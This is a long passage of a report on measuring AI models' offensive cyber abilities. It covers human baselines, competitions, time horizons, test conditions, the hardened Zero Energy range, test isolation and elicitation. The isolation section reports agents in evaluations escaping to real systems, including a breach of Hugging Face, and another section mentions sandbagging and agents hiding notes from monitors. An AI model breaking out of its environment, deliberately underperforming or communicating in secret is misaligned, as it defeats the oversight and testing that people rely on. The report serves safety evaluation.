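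The group without AI is the baseline. On the easiest of three attack chains, access to AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 among people with technical skills, but most of the study's estimates of AI's effect were not statistically significant. On the harder chains, almost nobody succeeded with or without AI.

The harder chains are therefore useless for separating tiers. If novices and technical participants both score close to zero, a model that solves one chain outscores both groups, and the developer cannot tell which tier the model has reached. A good baseline needs tasks that only some people in each tier can do.

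Volunteers lack a criminal's motives and also have less time. Participants in the RAND study had eight hours, whereas the non-expert in the template has several weeks. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* treats time as a separate attacker trait because patient attackers can research a target, wait for a good moment and learn from failed attempts. It cites a 2025 median of 14 days between an intruder entering a network and being detected, excluding preparation time.

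These differences can raise or lower the threshold. If volunteers give up sooner than real apprentices would, the threshold comes out too low and the developer may treat a harmless model as dangerous. Recruiting volunteers who are more skilled than the attackers they represent is a worse mistake for a safety argument, because the threshold comes out too high and a dangerous model may pass.

Results for people working with AI also go out of date quickly. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) gave the same challenges to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running models available in April 2026. It solved each one in under an hour, with little guidance and no meaningful security knowledge in the prompts, for less than $20 in total. The scores of people without AI remain valid, but on these challenges a current model exceeds any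 threshold a developer could derive from them.

### Expert estimates and graded suites

Experiments are slow and expensive, and researchers cannot recruit a representative sample of state hackers. Expert estimates cost less and can cover tasks that would take a volunteer days. But they are guesses, and people who have worked in security for years may misjudge what a beginner finds difficult.

UK AISI applies tiers to the tasks themselves, grading each by the skill and experience a person would need to complete it. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* uses 70 tasks from a suite of 96 for comparisons over time. Of these, 18 are for technical non-experts, 25 for apprentices, 19 for practitioners and 8 for experts, whom it defines as people with at least ten years of experience.

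Scores on the suite have risen quickly. According to UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, models succeeded on fewer than 9% of attempts at apprentice-level tasks in late 2023, and the best models reached 50% by late 2025.

The AI Security Institute first reported an expert-level score of 73% for Mythos Preview, but the model scored 4.4 points lower in a later round of tests. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* gives the later results as 71.4% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, 68.6% for Mythos Preview, 52.4% for GPT-5.4 and 48.6% for Anthropic's Opus 4.7. Small differences at this level mean little because there are few expert tasks. In the 70-task set, a single expert task accounts for 12.5 percentage points of the expert score.

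To turn a grade into a threshold, a developer would need a baseline showing how apprentices score on the whole suite. A model that solves half of the apprentice-level tasks may be no worse than an apprentice, because real apprentices might also fail half of them. The definition of apprentice level also varies. One passage in the *Frontier AI Trends Report* equates it with less than a year of experience, while the institute's later work and the template give one to three years.

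### Competition results

Hacking competitions attract thousands of motivated people and use new challenges whose answers are not yet online. *GPT-5 at CTFs* (Reworr, Petrov and Volkov, 2025) describes how Palisade Research, which studies dangerous AI abilities, entered OpenAI's GPT-5 in three competitions. The researchers pasted the challenges into ChatGPT or used OpenAI's coding agent Codex. When ChatGPT produced a wrong solution, they showed it the error message, and it corrected the solution.

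| Competition | GPT-5's place | Share of active teams it beat |
|---|---|---|
| ASIS CTF (qualifying round) | 25th of 368 | 93% |
| CorCTF | 49th of 474 | 90% |
| snakeCTF (qualifying round) | 43rd of 518 | 92% |

GPT-5 was in the top three for a third of the ASIS event. Reworr and colleagues conclude that publicly available AI outperforms 93% of human experts in elite competitions. That figure is based on only the 368 teams that solved at least one challenge. Among all 715 registered teams, GPT-5 beat 97%.

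GPT-5 also finished one place behind the team then ranked third in the world and one place ahead of the team ranked seventh. This is weak evidence that GPT-5 was among the world's best, because 24 teams finished above it and the third-ranked team, which came 24th in this qualifying round, probably did not show its full ability.

A place in a competition does not translate directly into a tier, because the organisers rank teams rather than individuals and do not record how many years each player has worked in security. Beating most of an elite field is good evidence that a model exceeds an apprentice, but finishing near the bottom is poor evidence that it does not, since an apprentice might finish there too. Competition results are therefore more useful for showing that a model is too capable than for supporting an inability argument.

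The human baseline is also changing, because competitors now use AI. Reworr and colleagues observed that at least one in four participants did so at a competition they attended. IT Brief New Zealand's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026) describes an event where the training company Hack The Box separated 120 teams using AI agents from 958 human-only teams. Unless organisers enforce such a separation, a competition no longer gives a baseline for people working without AI.

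Hack The Box's *The AI Accelerated Cyber Team* reports that two teams solved every challenge in the company's business competition in 2024, three in 2025, and 15 in 2026. The company cautions that the number and mix of challenges also changed. A model that beat 90% of teams in 2024 may therefore have very different abilities from one that did so in 2026.

### The length of task a model can complete

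Another approach is to describe ability by the time a human expert would need. METR developed this measure, called a time horizon, for software work in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). Testers record how long people take on each task and how often the model succeeds at it. They then fit a curve in which success becomes less likely as tasks get longer:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

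Here p is the model's chance of success, t is the time a person needs, and b sets how steeply p falls as t increases. When t equals h, the chance is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. The 80% horizon is shorter. If h is 60 minutes and b is 1, the 80% horizon is 15 minutes. Published horizons are therefore comparable only if they use the same success rate.

Peters (2025), in *AI task length horizons in offensive cybersecurity*, made an early estimate for hacking from five benchmarks and described it as a rough research note. UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* uses the institute's own test suite and an 80% success rate. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports a Lyptus Research study with ten professional security experts. The AISI and Lyptus studies both limit the number of tokens, the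 small units of text that a model reads and writes.

| Estimate | Success rate | Token limit per task | Time horizon | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peters, best models of mid-2025 | 50% | Not stated | 6 minutes | About 5 months |
| UK AISI, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80% | 2.5 million | 16 minutes | 4.7 months since late 2024 |
| The Decoder, on Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex | 50% | 2 million | About 3 hours | 5.7 months since 2024 |

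The three agree roughly on the pace of progress. They agree much less on how long the horizons are, partly because they cover different models and partly because their human times come from different sources. Peters relied mainly on the fastest team's time in each competition. In a later discussion, Peters accepted that a typical expert would not match this time, and that using it could be a significant reason why the horizons were so much shorter than METR's for software. *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation* (2025), also from Palisade Research, measured a horizon against the top 1% of human teams in a competition with 8,129 registered teams, which would also make the horizon shorter.

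For one of GPT-5's competition tasks, breaking a signature scheme, this choice changes the human solving time by a factor of about 14. The fastest human team took 25 minutes, and the median time was 5 hours 52 minutes. GPT-5 Pro needed 35 minutes. The human times are measured from when the organisers published the task, so they include any sleep and work on other challenges, and they cover only the 32 of 368 teams that found the answer.

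Timing experts individually avoids these problems but introduces others. In its paper, METR notes that the people it timed knew less about the background of each task than an employee would, which made them slower, and were probably more skilled than the average software engineer, which made them faster. UK AISI has timed people on just over a third of its cyber tasks and uses expert estimates for the rest. It has only a few human times for its six longest tasks.

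The horizon also depends on how much compute the tester allows. In UK AISI's *More compute, more capability*, raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens per task increased the horizon of the best models from roughly 2 hours to 14 hours.

Even an accurate time horizon does not identify a threat-actor tier. A task that takes an expert one hour might take an apprentice a week, and a data analyst might never finish it. To use time horizons in the template, a developer would need evidence about how long people in each tier take, but the published estimates mostly concern experts. Time horizons are more useful for showing how fast models are improving, and therefore how soon a threshold may need review.

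### When models pass the top of the scale

A test can measure a model's capability only within the range of difficulty its tasks cover. UK AISI's longest narrow task takes an expert 12 hours, and only six take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, even with the 2.5 million token limit. GPT-5.5 solved five every time, and the sixth as well once the institute removed the limit. The institute wrote in May 2026 that without the limit, success rates were too high to calculate a time horizon. Its later estimate of 14 hours is longer than the longest task, so it probably comes from extending the fitted curve beyond the tasks tested.

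A conclusion is still possible in the template's example, because a model that solves expert-level tasks has exceeded the apprentice threshold, and the inability argument for the data analyst has failed. The difficulty arises in risk models with stronger attackers, such as when a developer wants to argue that a model would not lift a cybersecurity expert to the level of a state. A score of 100% shows only that the model's ability is at least as high as the suite can measure, not how far it is from the next tier.

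Testers have responded with harder tests. UK AISI's simulated corporate network, The Last Ones, would take a human expert an estimated 20 hours to complete. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts, and a newer version succeeded in 6 of 10. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint report by UK AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), counted four publicly released models that had completed it by July 2026. The report also found that Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, completed it in 1 of 10 attempts.

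Harder tests are also harder to baseline against human performance. METR warns in its paper that it may be impractical to build long, difficult tasks with human completion times, partly because people often have to grade them by hand. The 20-hour figure is an estimate. Sperisen and colleagues want future tests to include defenders who can detect and counter an attack, but note that the result would then also depend on the defenders' skill.

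Another response is to compare models with each other. The joint report places them on a scale calculated from their results on many tasks, on which 400 points correspond to a tenfold increase in the odds of solving a task. A model with a 50% chance of solving a task would have about a 91% chance with 400 more points. Testers can extend the scale upwards by adding harder tasks, and they do not need to time people on them. But the scale is not linked to human skill, so a developer cannot use it to tell whether a model performs like an apprentice or a state. The same limit applies when UK AISI reports that an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, performs like a closed model released four months earlier.

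### Conservative thresholds

Even a well-measured baseline describes only how the model performed in the test, and attackers may later get it to perform better. States may have private training data, and Goemans and colleagues point out that some people who find better ways to use a model have an incentive not to publish them. To allow for this, they propose conservative thresholds, set low enough that an improvement after release does not necessarily make the model dangerous.

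In a hypothetical test, apprentices solve 60% of the tasks. A developer who sets the threshold at 60% would clear a model that scores 55%. A more cautious developer might set it at 45%, so that the same model fails, because a modest improvement could bring the model level with an apprentice. Some harmless models will also fail at the lower threshold, and their developers will have to justify release in another way.

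Goemans and colleagues do not say how large the margin should be, but later tests indicate the size of the gains it would have to cover. In the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, two weeks of work on a leading model's scaffold (the software that gives it tools and instructions) raised its success rate by nearly 10 percentage points. The larger token limit increased the time horizon sevenfold. At a doubling time of 4.7 months, new models would take about 13 months to achieve the same increase.

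The necessary margin also seems to have grown. UK AISI explains that letting an agent run longer in tests rarely changed the results until recently, because many models soon got stuck. A small margin might have been enough for those models. Newer models gain more from extra computing, so a threshold that was cautious in 2024 may not be cautious now.

A margin works best when capability improves gradually. The first version of Mythos Preview that UK AISI tested could not complete Cooling Tower, a simulated attack on an industrial control system, while the newer version completed it in 3 of 10 attempts. A developer relying on the first result would have had no warning from any threshold above zero completions.

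The choice of margin matters most for open-weight models, because the developer cannot withdraw them or add safeguards if the margin turns out to be too small. By UK AISI's measurements, GLM-5.2, an open-weight model released in June 2026, performs about as well as Opus 4.6 on the institute's narrow cyber tasks. Opus 4.6 is one of the models with which Claude Code solved RAND's challenges for less than $20.

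## Specifying the conditions of the test

A performance threshold applies only under the conditions of a particular test. A model that scores below an apprentice when it works alone for an hour might outscore the apprentice if it had better tools, more time or a person telling it which file to read. A developer therefore has to specify the evaluation setup (the form of the test) and the rest of the evaluation setting, such as the model's tools and budget and the defences it faces, before comparing a score with a threshold.

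### The three evaluation setups

Goemans and colleagues distinguish three setups. In a fully automated evaluation, an AI agent attempts the tasks alone. In an automated evaluation with human oversight, an evaluator watches the agent and may give it hints. In a human uplift experiment, some people attempt the tasks with the model's help through a chat interface, others attempt them without the model, and testers compare the results.

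The uplift experiment is the most direct test of the claim in the template's example, because the claim is about what a data analyst could do with the system and the experiment gives the system to data analysts. It also shows practical obstacles that an automated test misses, such as a user who misunderstands the model's instructions or cannot tell when it is wrong. But like human baselines, such experiments are expensive, and the volunteers may differ from the attackers they represent.

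An experiment with a chat interface also leaves out attackers who build an agent around the model. Automated tests cover such attacks, and testers can repeat them many times. They show what the model can do without help from its user during the attack. But someone still has to build the agent, choose its tools and connect it to the target, and in a test that person is usually a specialist. If the agent succeeds, the test doesn't show whether a novice could have set it up.

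Human oversight is useful when a small obstacle stops an otherwise capable model. On the Cybench website task, for example, GPT-4o captured the flag after a hint named the file it had missed. A fully automated test would have recorded only a failure. Whether that hint was fair depends on who the attacker is in the risk model. A security professional might have found the file and told the model about it, but a data analyst probably could not have. A developer who tests with human oversight, as Goemans and colleagues do in their example, therefore has to limit the hints to what that attacker would know.

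RAND's hacking challenges illustrate why a risk model may need more than one setup. The agent Claude Code solved the harder attack chains that had defeated almost all the volunteers, including those who used AI models through a chat interface. The agent ran newer models, so the change of setup explains only part of the difference. The setup matters because an agent can write a script and run it immediately, whereas a chat user has to run the script and report what happened. Sperisen and colleagues accept that some non-technical users may find an agent daunting to install, but they think this barrier is dropping quickly, partly because chatbots can help with the installation.

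An inability argument fails if the model succeeds in any setup that the attacker could realistically reproduce, so a developer who wants to release a model has a reason to test as few setups as possible. Goemans and colleagues ask developers to support their choice of setups with expert input, which may include a record of existing practice, an analysis of what each setup can prove, and validation by outsiders. They do not say how many setups are enough.

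### What a published result has to state

Even when the setup is clear, a result such as "3 of 10 attempts" is hard to interpret without the other conditions of the test. A published result should state at least these:

| Condition | What the reader needs to know |
|---|---|
| Tools and scaffolding | What software the agent could use, and how elaborate its scaffold was |
| Token and time budget | The limit for each attempt, and whether the model reached it |
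| Number of attempts | How many the testers started, how many they counted, and why they excluded any |
| Hints | What the instructions or the evaluator revealed about the target |
| Starting access | Whether the model began outside the network, inside it or with a working login |
| Active defenders | Whether people or software watched for the attack and responded |
| Patch level | How up to date the target's software was |
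| Safeguards | Whether the model's refusals and filters were on or off |
| Definition of success | What the model had to achieve, and whether partial progress counted |

Tools and token budget determine how much of its ability a model can use. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) gives these conditions for The Last Ones, UK AISI's simulated corporate network. The model worked through a simple agent that alternated between reasoning and acting. It could use Kali Linux, an operating system that comes with security-testing tools, and some additional hacking tools. Each run could use up to 100 million tokens, and the software condensed the record of earlier work so that long runs could continue. Larger budgets often raise scores, so a reader who knows only that a model failed cannot tell whether it lacked the ability or reached the token limit.

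The number of attempts matters because agents are inconsistent. The tests in *AgentCyberRange* (2026), a benchmark made up of several simulated networks, showed high variation from run to run. If a model succeeds in a fraction p of its attempts, and the attempts are independent, its chance of succeeding at least once in n attempts is:

1 − (1 − p)^n

If Mythos Preview's true success rate on The Last Ones was 30%, as its first result suggests, an attacker who could try five times would have an 83% chance of succeeding at least once. A tester who ran it five times would have a 17% chance of seeing only failures, and might conclude that the model was incapable. Even ten failures in ten attempts are consistent with a true success rate of up to 26%, at the 95% confidence level. However, a real attacker may not get ten attempts, because a failed attempt can alert the target. The number of attempts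 a test should allow therefore depends on the defenders assumed in the risk model.

A change in the definition of success can turn a failure into a partial success. The Last Ones has 32 steps, which testers group into nine milestones. When Mythos Preview became the first model to complete all 32 steps, the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Counting only complete attacks would have given Opus 4.6 a score of zero, although it completed half the steps on average and a skilled person might have been able to continue from there. But an average can also overstate what a model achieved, because the steps differ in difficulty and a model that misses the last one never gets the data.

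Testers also have to state whether they turned the safeguards off. If the safeguards are on, a low score may mean only that the model refused to try. A test with safeguards on is still useful as evidence that they work.

### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

The conditions on the list changed as UK AISI built harder ranges. The Last Ones was its first step beyond isolated CTF tasks. According to The Decoder, the range simulates a company network with four subnets (separate sections) and about 20 machines. The model starts with access to the network and has to steal sensitive data from a protected internal database. The designers built in a route for it to find.

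The network has no active defenders or defensive tools, and the model is not penalised for actions that would normally set off an alarm. This makes the range easier to attack than a well-run company network, so failure is reassuring but success is harder to interpret, as with undefended CTF tasks. The AI Security Institute concluded that Mythos Preview could at least attack small, weakly defended networks to which it already had access, but the institute could not say for sure whether the model could attack well-defended ones.

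Failure can also be misleading, because failing an early step in a long chain leaves the model's ability to complete later steps untested. The first version of Mythos Preview failed Cooling Tower, the institute's industrial range, but the institute explained that the model got stuck in the ordinary IT sections. The result therefore provided little evidence about its ability to attack industrial systems, and would have been weak support for a developer's claim that the model posed little risk to power stations or factories.

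After a newer version of the model succeeded, UK AISI commented that large jumps in capability can occur without a new model release, since a later version of the same model can also change the estimate. A published result should therefore identify the exact version tested, especially if it was tested before release. Otherwise, a developer could cite one version's failure to support releasing another.

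In April 2026, the institute warned that networks without defences would soon be too easy to reveal differences between the most capable models. It planned to build hardened ranges, which have stronger security controls, and mentioned active monitoring, real-time incident response, and software that detects attacks on individual machines. Its next published range had only some of these defences.

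### Zero Energy

UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, describes results from the institute's hardest range to date. The range simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. It has stronger security controls than The Last Ones and, unlike that range, no planted route in. According to the technical report, UK AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the aim is to test whether models can find and exploit a route themselves.

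Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, reports that AISI built the range with SpecterOps, a US security company, and that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review its security architecture. The corporate, management and research sections each have their own system for logins and permissions. The protections include single sign-on, a dedicated workstation for administrators, signed or encrypted internal traffic, and software that looks for attacks on individual machines. Designing, building and securing the range took five months.

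Each model started on a Kali Linux machine with a connection to the network but no login for the company's systems. Its goal was to gain administrative control of the Windows systems in the research section, which it had to prove by recovering a particular administrator credential. The testers gave it only this objective. They had disabled the models' cyber safeguards, and the models worked without human help or internet access.

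| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed runs | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

All three models are from OpenAI. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that an infrastructure fault ended a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra early. Leaving that run out makes little difference, since counting it as a failure would still give the model 11 successes in 12. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all twelve of its runs, which implies a true success rate of at least 78% at the 95% confidence level, so its result was not a lucky attempt.

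*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) leads with the fastest run, which took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. The medians better indicate what the model usually needs. Some coverage also contrasted the five hours with the five months it took to build the range. Thesis9 objects that this contrast compares building a test with passing it, and does not show how long human attackers would take. The institute cannot say precisely how much harder Zero Energy is than The Last Ones. The result therefore does not place the models in a threat-actor tier, although it is hard to reconcile with a claim that they are below apprentice level.

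GPT-5.6 Sol's success against a weakly defended network did not predict success against a hardened one. The Decoder reports that Sol achieved the best result on The Last Ones, the weakly defended network, ahead of Claude Mythos 5. It failed every attempt on Zero Energy, the hardened network, although the institute thinks that more time, more tokens or different prompts might have changed this. An inability argument can also become outdated quickly. Sol came out in July 2026, and by November OpenAI had two models that could reliably do what Sol could not.

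To solve the range, the Astra models formed hypotheses about the hardened services, designed experiments to test them, combined what they learned from different systems, and built or repaired their own tools. The institute had not seen this behaviour in its earlier ranges. A range without a planted route can therefore reveal methods that the testers did not foresee. The 2024 template leaves the discovery of such methods to monitoring after release.

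Zero Energy used only the fully automated setup, and the institute did not measure how much the models could help a human attacker. The median cost of $168 is well within the $1,000 budget of the template's data analyst. But the testers also provided a version of the model without safeguards, a working agent and a connection to the target's network, all of which the analyst would need.

### Which way the caveats push the result

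The institute lists several ways Zero Energy differs from a real company. Most of these differences made the range easier, but some made it harder, and a few could have done either.

The biggest omission is human defenders. The range had automated protection on individual machines, but no person or AI system responded to the attack. This makes success easier, because a defender who noticed the intrusion could have blocked the model partway through. It is unclear how much easier. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run lasted less than a day, whereas defenders typically took 14 days to detect an intruder in 2025, so many companies might react too late. But human intruders often try to stay hidden, and Zero Energy did not require the models to do so, so defenders might detect them sooner. In AgentCyberRange, agents that faced defences left warning signals.

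Separate tests by the security company Irregular also suggest that this caveat is important. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares that model with GPT-5.6 Sol on tasks that each test a single skill. GPT-6 Astra's average success rate was 100% on simulated network attacks, against 94% for Sol, and 100% on finding and exploiting flaws, against 85%. On evasion, the two were almost equal, at 52% and 51%. The newer model had improved at skills that Zero Energy tests, but hardly at all at evasion, which the range mostly leaves out.

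The testers disabled a group of Windows security features, including one that protects stored login secrets, because the features did not work well on the simulated machines. This also makes the range easier to attack, but it would have changed the outcome only if the models' routes depended on something these features protect. A company that doesn't use these features would be equally exposed.

The software also lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards, although GPT-6.2 Astra took the test from 10 to 13 November. A fully updated network would have been harder to break into if the models used flaws that those updates fix, but not if they used only flaws that nobody had reported. The condition is fairly realistic, though, since companies often install updates late.

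The size of the network could have helped or hindered the models. A small network offers fewer ways in, and Zero Energy had no neglected old systems to exploit and no real users to trick. But the models also had less to explore and fewer irrelevant machines to waste time on. Real networks can be far larger. *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, 2026) used a university network with about 8,000 machines across 12 subnets. The Zero Energy results don't show whether the Astra models would find such a network easier or harder.

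The fictional company also ran everything on its own premises, without cloud services. The institute calls this unusual today, because most organisations rely on the cloud for logins and security. Attacking cloud services may require different skills, so the result is weak evidence about companies that depend on them. It is unclear whether leaving out cloud services makes the models look too capable or not capable enough.

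The most awkward caveat is that an error in the router's configuration let the models reach protected internal services without first breaking into the company's outward-facing machines. They still had no login, but in effect they started as an attacker who already had a foothold. This made the range easier, and the result does not show whether the models could have got in from outside. Although nobody planted a weakness deliberately, the error also weakens the claim that the models had to find every part of the route themselves.

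The error matters less for the comparison with The Last Ones, where models also start inside the network. Both results show what a model can do once it has some access, and by that measure Zero Energy is the harder range. In the next version, the institute plans to run separate tests for models that start outside the network and models that start with a foothold.

The goal was also narrow, since a model succeeded once it had the administrator credential and did not have to steal data, keep its access or cause damage. Those steps could take additional skill, although a real attacker with administrative control would already have completed much of the attack.

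Other conditions may have made the models look less capable than they are. Real attackers have internet access and can download tools or look up documentation. They can also improve the scaffold, spend more or guide the agent themselves, and the institute says that any of these could improve the results. It therefore calls the results "a floor, not a ceiling". This is right for the range itself, since a model that solves it has shown at least that much ability. But the models might not do as well against a real company, because the missing defenders and the accidental shortcut made the range easier.

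Because the safeguards were off, the results do not show what an ordinary user could do with the released model. Testing without safeguards is the correct condition for an inability argument, however, and that argument fails for both Astra models if the risk model is an attack on a company with defences similar to those in the test. To make the argument for better-defended companies, OpenAI would need evidence that the models fail against active defenders, with all protections on and no accidental foothold. The caveats leave open the possibility that the models would fail under those conditions, but they are not evidence of it. The NCSC told organisations to reassess their resilience without waiting for such a test.

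"Hardened" has no standard meaning, so readers need a list of the protections in each test to compare results on hardened targets. Irregular judged that GPT-6 Astra could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, but observed no successful attacks on "fully hardened targets". The same model solved Zero Energy, which the institute calls hardened, in every completed run. Both findings can be true, because Zero Energy had some protections turned off.

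### Isolating the test environment

Testers who give a capable model hacking tools and a target also have to keep it inside the test environment. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cyber evaluation reached outside systems and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI says that Astra, then an upcoming model, was not involved. Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, reports that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta all reached real systems during security evaluations that summer, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed credentials.

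These incidents are evidence about the models as well as failures by the testers. If a developer claims that a model cannot attack real organisations, a case in which it did so is a rebutting defeater, whatever the model scored on the intended tasks. The models used basic methods, so the incidents show that they could exploit careless security, which is consistent with the results on The Last Ones, but not that they could defeat strong defences.

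Poor isolation can also distort the scores. An agent with an unintended connection to the internet may find the answers there, as agents did in the Cybench evaluation described earlier. Runs can also affect each other. Sperisen and colleagues saw one model use progress that a different model had made on the same target, which saved it time and money. If agents can leave files or messages for later runs, ten attempts are no longer independent, and the success rate may be too high. Testers therefore need to isolate the runs from each other as well as from the outside world.

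Strict isolation makes the test less realistic. Without internet access, the models in Zero Energy could not look anything up, whereas a real attacker's agent could. This is dangerous for an inability argument because the test may understate what a model can do. A model might fail only because it lacked a tool that anyone can download. The risk of an escape may still justify the restriction, but evaluators have to mention it when they publish the result.

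In October 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), National Security Agency (NSA) and Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published guidance on such incidents, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*. It uses "super intelligence", the US government's preferred term for AI, and is mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little human supervision. Zero Energy fits that description well.

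The guidance consists of ten voluntary practices in five stages. Organisations prepare by putting technical controls in place and getting their staff ready to respond. They detect incidents by monitoring for unexpected activity and checking that the monitoring works and is secure. When an incident occurs, they collect evidence and shut the activity down, and they verify and strengthen containment before letting the agents resume. They then coordinate with affected parties, notify the government and share information with the public.

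The agencies define a control incident as one in which agents take significant, uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. This definition is useful for hacking tests, where the assigned task is to attack something. The testers ask the agent to break into the simulated research company, but not to break out of the simulation, even to complete that task.

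*Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) describes the document as the federal government's most detailed guidance on securing such test environments. The agencies tell testers to search the environment for ways agents could leave notes or communicate in secret, which would also help keep runs independent. They recommend testing the controls with people and AI systems before relying on them, and working with independent external auditors. They also want senior executives more closely involved in decisions to pause or restart a project.

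The recommendation on monitoring may be the hardest to follow. The agencies caution against relying solely on AI systems to watch and restrain the models in a test. Chris Painter, METR's president, told Congress the same month that frontier companies had come to rely almost entirely on such systems, because their tests produce too much data for researchers to go through. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy used 73.1 million tokens, probably more than a person could read during the run.

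## Checking that a low score means low ability

The evidence for an inability argument consists of failed attempts, but a careless test also produces failures. If testers give the model the wrong tools, stop it too early or misconfigure the target, its score falls and it looks safer. Developers have good reason to find and fix such problems on an ordinary benchmark, where a low score is bad publicity. They have less reason to do so in a test of dangerous abilities, because a low score helps to justify releasing the model.

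Goemans and colleagues identify two causes of a falsely low score. One is insufficient elicitation, when testers do not work hard enough to bring out an ability the model has. The other is sandbagging, when the model deliberately underperforms. They separately address mistakes in running or interpreting the test, and ask for independent reviews or secondary analyses to rule those out.

### Elicitation and the attacker in the risk model

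The amount of elicitation needed depends on the threat actor. Goemans and colleagues accept limited effort for unsophisticated attackers, but want the best available methods for sophisticated ones. Testers then refine the prompts, give the model tools such as a web browser, build a scaffold for it and fine-tune it on relevant data. They repeat this on a set of practice tasks until the model no longer fails for trivial reasons and further work brings little improvement. Ideally, they stop only when no known method would predictably produce a large gain.

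This rule has a weakness, because a team that has run out of ideas will see little improvement even if better ones exist. Goemans and colleagues therefore suggest that testers follow public leaderboards and developer forums to see what others achieve with similar models, although this misses anything people keep secret.

The lighter standard for unsophisticated attackers assumes that improving a model takes skill and money. In *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) improved an agent's results on tasks from a high-school hacking competition by more than 40% relative to its starting score. They used eight hours on one H100, a data-centre chip, with no outside data or help from a stronger model. That much computing costs well under the $1,000 budget of the template's data analyst. The analyst might not know how to improve an agent, but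 could download one that someone else had improved and published. The size of the gain may differ for current frontier models, because the study used a much weaker open-weight model and only 36 easy test tasks.

Refusals can also hide an ability. If testers cannot switch them off completely, they have to decide how to score a task that the model declined to do. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a cautious method from the company's biology tests, which counts every refusal as a success. On one test of 60 questions, this raised the model's score from 63% to 90%, above the expert baseline of 80%. The method gives the upper limit that an inability argument needs, but it corrects only for refusals, not for a poor prompt or a missing tool.

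When the attacker is a state, no evaluator can fully meet the standard. Fine-tuning works better with better examples, and a state may have some that evaluators lack, such as a private database of vulnerabilities. If a developer fine-tunes a model on its own data and the model still fails, the developer cannot be sure that the model would also fail after fine-tuning on the state's data, and cannot estimate the difference without that data. A government tester could use its own country's secret material, but would still not know what another country holds. Conservative thresholds leave some margin for this, but nobody outside the state can check whether the margin is large enough.

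### How scores rise with the budget

An agent with good prompts and tools can still run out of tokens before it finishes. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a study with Irregular published in March 2026, allowed up to 50 million tokens per attempt in AISI's tests and up to 1,000 turns in Irregular's. Recent models made productive use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than was typical in the field. About 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only after the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens, so a test that stopped at 10 million would have recorded them as failures.

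Attackers with modest funds can afford these budgets. At the 50 million limit, the average run cost about $10 and the most expensive less than $60, so an attacker with $1,000 could pay for about 100 runs. Testing costs much more because evaluators have to repeat many tasks several times.

In AISI's tests, each doubling of the token budget raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points. AISI gives the hypothetical example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time at 2 million tokens and might reach 30% at 50 million, a gain of about five points per doubling. That increase could take the model across a threshold. The study had too few runs to estimate true success rates precisely.

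A token limit affects the hardest tasks most. UK AISI compared the tokens agents needed for a task with the time a skilled person would take. A one-minute task needed thousands of tokens and an hour-long task millions, while a week of work would need billions. Under a fixed limit, models therefore run out of tokens on the long tasks. No model completed The Last Ones, the simulated corporate network, with a budget below 30 million tokens. The tasks models fail for this reason are often the ones that would show whether a model had reached a higher threat-actor tier.

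The token limit also affects estimates of progress. Across models released over the previous year, the upward trend in time horizons was about 60% steeper with a limit of 50 million tokens than with 2.5 million. A developer that tests every new model at the same low limit may therefore underestimate the newest model the most.

Testers can check whether their budget was large enough by plotting the success rate against the tokens used. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* measures how fast the score is still rising at the limit:

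g = (y(B) − y(B/2)) / log₁₀(2)

Here y(B) is the success rate at the full budget and y(B/2) the rate at half of it. The gain in percentage points for a tenfold increase in tokens is g. If a model solves 60% of tasks with 25 million tokens and 62% with 50 million, g is about 6.6. The researchers call growth weak when g is below 1. On the institute's 71 CTF tasks, g was still above 1 at 50 million tokens for all ten models they examined.

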